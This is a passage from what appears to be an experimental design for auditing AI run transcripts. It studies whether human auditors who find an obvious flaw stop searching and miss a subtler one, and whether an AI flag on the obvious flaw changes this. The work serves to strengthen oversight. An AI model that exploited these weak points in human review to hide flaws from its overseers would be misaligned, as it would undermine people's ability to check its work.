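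Forty-two auditors would make three equal groups of 14. The total is close to the 40 or so that Hollingworth and colleagues calculated for their forest experiment. The standard deviation is a guess, so a pilot should come first.

At 40 minutes per transcript, each auditor would spend 32 hours reading 48 runs, or about 1,340 hours for the whole group. Ten-minute excerpts would cut this to 8 hours each, but they would also give auditors less reason to stop early, and stopping early may be the main cause of the effect in long transcripts. A team with only ten auditors could reliably detect a drop of about 20 points. Several organizations could share triplets and pool their results.

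A fourth version of each run, with both flaws and an AI flag on the loud one, would test whether the flag has the same effect as an auditor's own first find. If auditors found the quiet flaw less often in this version than when it was alone, the flag would not have prevented satisfaction of search. If they found it less often than in the version with both flaws and no flag, the flag would have caused more misses.
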